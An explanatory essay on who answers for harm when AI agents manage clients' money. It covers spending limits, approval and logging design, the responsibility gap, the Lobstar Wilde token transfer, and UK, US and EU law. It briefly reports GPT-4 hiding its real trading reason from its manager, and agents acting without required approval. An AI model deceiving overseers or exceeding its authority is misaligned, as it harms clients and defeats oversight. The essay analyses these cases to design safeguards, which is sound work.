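Tests are least reliable for rare disasters. If 200 attempts to make the agent wire money to a stranger all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. That is far too high when one success could empty a client's account, so the firm needs limits that hold even when the model is wrong.

The system could let the agent trade up to $5,000 a week without asking the client, with the limit applying to the total so that the agent can't avoid it by splitting a large trade into small ones. The client would have to approve anything she couldn't easily undo, such as a payment to a new recipient or the transfer of a retirement account. A sale of more than a tenth of her shares should also need her approval, partly because she might owe tax on it.

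Ordinary software should enforce these limits. In Liu's negotiations, models made a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of cases. In an early comparison by Kurz and colleagues, a fixed program made the right decision in all 42 runs, a single AI agent in 30 and a team of agents in 22. The AI agents matched the program after the researchers improved the interface, though they cost more to run.

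A client's approval should apply to a particular action and the facts behind it. Kurz and colleagues give the example of a client with €1.2 million in cash and a debt of 1.4 million Swiss francs. On January 14, 2015, paying the debt would have cost about €1.17 million. A day later, the franc's jump had raised the cost to €1.36 million, so a plan she had approved on the 14th would have left her about €162,000 short. In their design, a change in the evidence cancels the approval, and the agent must ask again.

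Venable's *Artificial Intelligence in Investment Management* (2025) advises firms to keep records showing that they review and test a model's outputs and that the outputs fit the client's mandate. The log of each override should contain what the client said, what the agent did, the facts and software version it used, and its reason. The software should record the facts and actions automatically, because the agent's account may be unreliable. In the insider trading experiment, GPT-4 usually hid its real reason for the trade from its manager.

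Reviewers can then look for patterns across clients. If the agent delayed 30 of 100 large withdrawals but only one of 100 deposits of the same size, the firm would have to explain the difference, even if each delay had a plausible reason.

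## Deciding who answers for harm

A good log shows what an agent did with a client's savings, but someone still has to decide who answers for any harm. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame, legal liability is about whom a court or regulator can act against, and the duty to compensate is about who should pay for the loss. A person can owe compensation without doing anything wrong. For example, a driver whose brakes fail without warning may deserve no blame, but her insurer may still have to pay the pedestrian she hit.

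With investments, the questions of blame, penalty and compensation can easily have different answers. Suppose two firms run identical agents, and each agent sells a client's $160,000 share fund without asking her. The first sale comes just before shares rise by 25%, so that client misses a gain of $40,000. The second comes a year later, just before shares fall by 10%, so that client avoids a loss of $16,000. The firms deserve the same blame because they behaved identically, and a regulator could penalise both, but only the first client has a loss to recover.

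### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. In his account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose to act differently. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who had control, because the operator can learn from it what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

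A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do this; the manufacturer chose a suitable learning method, but the lift has since changed its own settings. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes to improve. Even a proof that it will eventually perform well doesn't rule out any particular mistake.

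Matthias concludes that society must either stop using these machines, which seems unrealistic, or accept that they do some harm for which it would be unjust to blame anyone.

The main reply is that control over a risk can be enough to make a firm responsible for it. A firm can't predict each of its agent's trades, but it chooses the agent's objective, defaults and limits. If it lets the agent move a client's whole balance at once, it has exposed her to the worst mistake the agent could make, even if it can't predict what that mistake will be. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. That may be true of a 90-floor tower with 16 lifts, but a firm managing a retirement account usually has safer options, such as capping transfers,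 requiring approval or using fixed rules.

Changes in the technology have also narrowed the gap. Part of the problem for Matthias was that nobody can read what a neural network has learned, and that some networks keep learning while in use. Companies now usually fix what a language model has learned before releasing it. After that, the changes are mostly to the agent's stored notes, which are ordinary text that a person can read. The network itself remains hard to interpret, so the notes will explain only some errors.

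Some harm will occur even when everyone has taken reasonable care, but the client doesn't have to bear the loss. Matthias points out that society already spreads the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance, and a firm can do the same on its own. If an agent with 10,000 clients makes one unpredictable error a year, costing $50,000, the firm could cover the loss by charging each client an extra $5 a year, without anyone having to take the blame.

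### An agent that gave away its tokens

In February 2026 an AI agent named Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger a large amount of cryptocurrency when it should have sent a few hundred dollars' worth. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, valued the transfer at about $250,000. The agent's owner, Nik Pash, put it at roughly $450,000 in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he published under the name pashpashpash. Whale Alert valued it at $441,788 in *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR (~$442K, ~5% supply)* (2026) and reported that the recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000. All three valuations multiply the number of tokens by the market price, but a memecoin's price could collapse if someone tried to sell that many.

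The reports also give different causes for the transfer. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes it to a misreading of the stranger's request, and Whale Alert mentions a likely decimal or interface error. According to Pash, the agent understood the request but was wrong about what was in its wallet.

Pash ran the agent on OpenClaw, open-source software for building agents, and gave it trading tools, a social media account and a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online.

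The conversation then crashed because a tool's name in one message exceeded a 200-character limit, and the model's supplier rejected every further request that contained that message. Pash had to start a new session, which erased the conversation, and told the agent to catch up by reading its old messages. The agent relearned its habit of giving, but not that it already held millions of tokens, because it had never saved that to a file. When a stranger asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought about $300 worth of tokens. It then checked its balance, found 52 million tokens, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all, which was nearly 1,500 times the intended amount.

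| Party | What it controlled | What it could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supplier | The model's training and the 200-character limit | That a model may misread a balance, but not what this wallet held |
| OpenClaw's developers | How the agent saved facts, and what survived a crash | That sessions crash and lose unsaved facts |
| Pash, as deployer | The wallet, the tools, the permissions and the software version | That a reset erases facts, and that an agent with a wallet can overpay |
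| Pash, as user | The instruction to carry on after the reset | That the agent would go back to giving tokens away |

OpenClaw's developers had anticipated part of the problem, and their software prompts an agent to save important facts before it condenses a long conversation. But it had no similar safeguard for a crash. Pash was running an older version and believes a newer one had already fixed the error that caused the crash. He also understood how the memory worked and, by his own account, "still had an oversight that cost real money". He mentions no cap on transfers, and a $1,000 limit would have prevented the loss.

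Pash therefore seems to bear most of the responsibility, but he deserves little blame, because he was experimenting with his own wallet and the tokens had been a gift. Nobody owed him compensation either. He reports that the publicity increased trading in the token, which earned fees for the agent, and that by the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000.

A developer in a similar case might argue that nobody could have predicted that a limit on the length of a name would empty a wallet. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on personal injuries and US negligence law, argues that this kind of defence misplaces responsibility by excusing developers because the path to the harm was novel or obscure. If the same reasoning were applied to money, the question would be whether an agent with a wallet might send too much, which anyone could foresee.

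The answer would be very different if Pash had been a company selling the agent to our client. She wouldn't have chosen the software version or the permissions, and she couldn't have known that a reset would make the agent forget what it owned. The company would then be responsible for nearly everything in the deployer's row.

### If the agent copies her panic sale

The mistaken transfer was a malfunction, whereas an agent that copied our client's panic sale would be working as designed. Suppose her share fund falls from $200,000 to $160,000 while she is on a flight. Her agent predicts that she would sell, so it sells, and the shares then return to their old price. This leaves no responsibility gap, even if nobody could have predicted the hour of the trade. The firm made copying her the agent's objective, let it act when she couldn't answer, and set no limit on how much it could sell.

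The answer changes with how the sale came about.

| How the sale came about | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|
| She ordered it after a clear warning | She does |
| She ordered it, and a firm that owed her advice gave none | The firm, for the missing advice |
| She had written a rule to sell after a 20% fall | She does, unless the rule plainly didn't fit the circumstances |
| The firm had set the agent to copy her when she was out of reach | The firm |
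| The firm had told the agent to hold, but the model sold anyway | The firm, which may have a claim against the model's developer |
| She had connected her own general agent to a broker | Unclear, because it depends on what the agent's supplier led her to expect |

In the fourth case, the firm might say the client agreed to it by ticking a box marked "trade as I would". That would help the firm only if she understood that the agent would copy her worst decisions as well as her best. Her two earlier sales don't amount to an instruction either, since she may regret both.

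The firm's best defence is that she would have sold anyway, in which case the agent cost her nothing. Suppose there was a 70% chance that she would have sold as soon as she landed. The agent then took away a 30% chance of avoiding a $40,000 loss:

0.3 × $40,000 = $12,000

But the firm owed her advice as well as obedience, so the fairer comparison is with what she would have done after a proper warning. If a warning would have cut the chance of a sale to 40%, the firm's failure cost her twice as much:

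0.6 × $40,000 = $24,000

The choice of comparison matters even more in a court that asks only what would probably have happened. She would get nothing under the first comparison, because she would probably have sold, and the full $40,000 under the second, because she would probably have held.

This defence also rewards the firm for claiming that its model of her is accurate. A court should ask for evidence of that accuracy, because the models that He and colleagues tested predicted sales poorly.

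The developer of the underlying model is less responsible, because it didn't decide that the agent should copy the client's decisions and knew nothing about her savings. It would share the responsibility if it had advertised the model as a reliable way to predict investors' decisions or hidden a fault it knew about.

### Why the software cannot answer for itself

One way to close a responsibility gap would be to make the agent itself legally responsible, and scholars have increasingly proposed making AI agents legal persons. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent is not currently a legal person and has no assets to pay a judgment. If only the agent owed a duty, the duty would therefore be unenforceable.

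Making the agent a legal person wouldn't settle who answers for harm. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who observes that for two thousand years the law has recognised nonhuman persons, including Roman associations, Hindu idols and rivers. Each has acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without such a person, so Rajagopalan thinks the real problem is enforcement.

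In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) reach a similar conclusion by separating an agent's legal status from the question of who answers for its conduct. They argue that a court can treat an agent's conduct as intentional under a particular law without granting the agent any rights, and can then attribute that conduct to a person or company. In its summary of their argument, the law firm Jones Walker lists developers, deployers, users and integrators (companies that build the model into other systems) as candidates.

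### Three routes to a duty

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, note that many laws depend on what a person intended. Software has no intentions in the human sense, so a company might escape liability by letting software do what its staff could not lawfully do on purpose. They propose that courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable results of its actions, or could judge the people behind it by an objective standard, such as reasonable care. The law sometimes requires proof of a person's state of mind to protect her freedom, for example so that fear of being sued doesn't stop her from speaking, but Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no such freedom to protect.

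They also hold that nobody should be able to reduce a duty by replacing a person with an AI. A firm whose agent performs a fiduciary's functions would owe the client the highest standard of care, just as if it employed a human adviser. If several companies build a system, each company's duty would depend on its role. A warning to users would not excuse careless design.

Their approach can also work against the client. A person who uses an AI is responsible for what it does on her behalf, so if our client's agent buys a $900 washing machine, she has to pay for it even if she didn't know about the purchase. That is fair to the shop, which had no way of knowing what she had told her agent. To get the money back, she would have to claim it from the firm that supplied the agent, if the firm was at fault.

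In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), Marks objects that Ayres and Balkin don't explain when an AI counts as performing a fiduciary's functions. Marks proposes that courts examine how a company markets and designs its system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. On this view, what a system tells a user can create a duty for its deployer. Suppose a general chatbot tells our client, "Leave your retirement savings to me, and I'll do what's best for you," and she does. The deployer could then owe her loyalty, care and confidentiality in managing those savings, even if it never advertised the chatbot as an adviser.

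The deployer would take on only those duties of a licensed adviser that fit what the system had undertaken to do, and couldn't avoid them with standard terms of service. This would help a client who connects her own agent to a broker, because the supplier could no longer defend itself by calling its product a general tool. But the results would be hard to predict, because some users trust a system that has never claimed any authority. Marks treats these cases differently from those in which a company sells its system as an adviser.

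Marks thinks courts could act now, without new legislation, because they have long recognised fiduciary relationships from the facts, including trust and vulnerability. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers. They rely on the law of agency, which requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions. The disagreement is therefore partly about which body of law applies. Until courts have decided some cases, a client can't count on Marks being right.

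Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want Congress to impose the duty on both developers and deployers. It would apply only while an agent acts with authority that a user has delegated, and only within that task. They model this limit on the federal law on employee pensions, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. The duty would include at least four obligations:

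- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's choices
- prevent the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests
- use the user's data only for her task, unless she consents to more
- obtain the user's affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions, or before actions in sensitive fields such as finance

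The fourth obligation would address the panic sale most directly, because the agent would need our client's consent to sell while she was on her flight. Congress would have to decide whether a box she ticked months earlier counts as consent. If it did, firms could meet the obligation on the day she opened the account and never ask her again.

There is a stronger case for putting the duty on deployers than on developers. A deployer chooses the product menu and the permissions, and can ask the client questions. A developer that sells access to a general model doesn't see the menu, the permissions or the client's answers, so it can't judge whether a particular trade is good for the client. It could still owe the client narrower duties, such as telling deployers about known faults and not training the model to favour a sponsor.

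### Giving the duty consequences

Andrew Lo has argued that a duty is ineffective if breaching it has no consequences. A human adviser who betrays a client can lose their licence or career, or even go to prison, but software can't be punished in these ways. The consequences therefore have to fall on the companies involved and the people who run them.

Genasci Smith and colleagues say that lawsuits by clients won't be enough, because clients can't see most breaches of loyalty and each breach usually costs them little. Suppose a firm's agent puts 1,500 clients in a fund that costs each of them an extra $1,400 a year, and the firm keeps the $2.1 million. If one client in 100 finds out and gets her money back, the firm pays $21,000. A court would have to award each successful client at least 100 times her loss for those claims alone to make the practice unprofitable. A regulator that discovered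 the practice could instead order the firm to repay everyone.

Regulators first have to learn what happened. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that companies report incidents in which an agent acts without authority, causes financial damage or seriously departs from its instructions. They also want agents to carry digital credentials. An agent often logs in with its user's details, so the bank can't tell the two apart. With credentials, the bank could check who the user is, which company controls the agent, and what the user has authorised it to do. A court would then have a record linking a harmful payment to the company responsible.

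### The case against new duties

Opponents of new duties can argue that the old ones already apply. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report to the board of Britain's FCA, concluded that the country's overall framework for financial regulation remains sound. Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, named executives answer for what happens in their part of a firm, and no firm that took part in the review argued for changing that. Firms asked for clearer explanations of how the existing rules apply to AI. Regulated firms may prefer guidance to new obligations, but the argument against new duties is still good where a firm already owes a duty, because using software doesn't release the firm from it.

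New rules could also become outdated quickly. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models in the months the review took, and warned against rushing to write rules. A law requiring approval for each transaction, for example, might protect clients from today's agents but also keep clients from benefiting from better ones.

A badly designed duty would do more harm than none. If a firm had to compensate clients for every investment loss, it would stop offering them shares. Suppose our client has $360,000 after the market fall, including $160,000 in shares, and there is a 40% chance that shares will drop by another 10%. The firm would expect to pay her:

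0.4 × $16,000 = $6,400

A fee of 0.3% would bring in only $1,080. The firm could protect itself by moving everything she owns into cash, which might leave her with too little to retire on. People whom no firm will serve also lose money, though nobody gets sued for those losses. Mills reports that only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice and that £300 billion sits in accounts paying low interest.

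This objection is much weaker against liability for bad conduct than against liability for bad outcomes. The law could treat errors in carrying out an order differently from investment decisions. If an agent sends $160,000 when the client asked for $16,000, the firm should cover the loss even if it wasn't careless, because it can insure against such errors and the client can't prevent them. If the agent recommends a sensible portfolio that then falls, the firm should pay only if it acted carelessly or disloyally.

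The argument that existing law is enough is weakest for general chatbots, which may fall outside financial regulation altogether. According to Mills, about 26% of British consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but few realise that the formal routes to compensation won't apply. A narrow duty on companies whose chatbots give personal financial advice would fill this gap without adding to the obligations of already regulated firms.

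### Where the law stands

In Britain, regulated firms answer for their agents under existing rules. Mills expects these rules to become harder to apply as agents act more independently, because a manager may struggle to show that she took reasonable steps to control a system that another company supplies and updates. Unclear liability also makes agents less useful, because a bank that doesn't know who will pay for an outside agent's mistakes will probably ask the customer to confirm every step. Mills recommended that the FCA consider a framework for identifying and authorising agents and holding them to account, and that it review within three to six months how people use general-purpose AI for financial decisions.

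The FCA published the review in July 2026. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, welcomed it and said that relying on the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, had been critical to keeping pace with AI. He said the recommendations build on work already under way.

On November 24, the FCA gave more detail in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain accountable even when another company supplies the technology. A technology company may itself need authorisation if its agent gives regulated advice, arranges financial products or facilitates payments, and it may have to check again each time it adds a feature. The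 FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with technology companies, financial firms and policymakers. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reported on November 30 that the regulator had since given firms examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits.

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI agents. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, proposed in June 2026, would require companies that provide agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency. It would also forbid agents from benefiting their providers at users' expense. In August, Genasci Smith and colleagues described it as a discussion draft with an uncertain future in the Senate. They also identified a gap in the bill, which would have the government's standards agency develop credentials for agents but wouldn't make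 using them a condition of registration.

For now, American clients depend mainly on older rules, such as the fiduciary duty that the SEC applies to robo-advisers. FINRA warned firms in its December 2025 annual oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and make decisions in many steps that are hard to trace. These warnings help brokers decide what to supervise, but they don't give clients a new right to compensation.

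The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if nobody was careless. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove, provided the injured person shows that a defect is likely.

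However, the directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. A European client might recover the cost of restoring family photographs that a defective agent deleted, but if the agent sold her shares at the bottom of the market, she would have to rely on her contract and on financial regulation.
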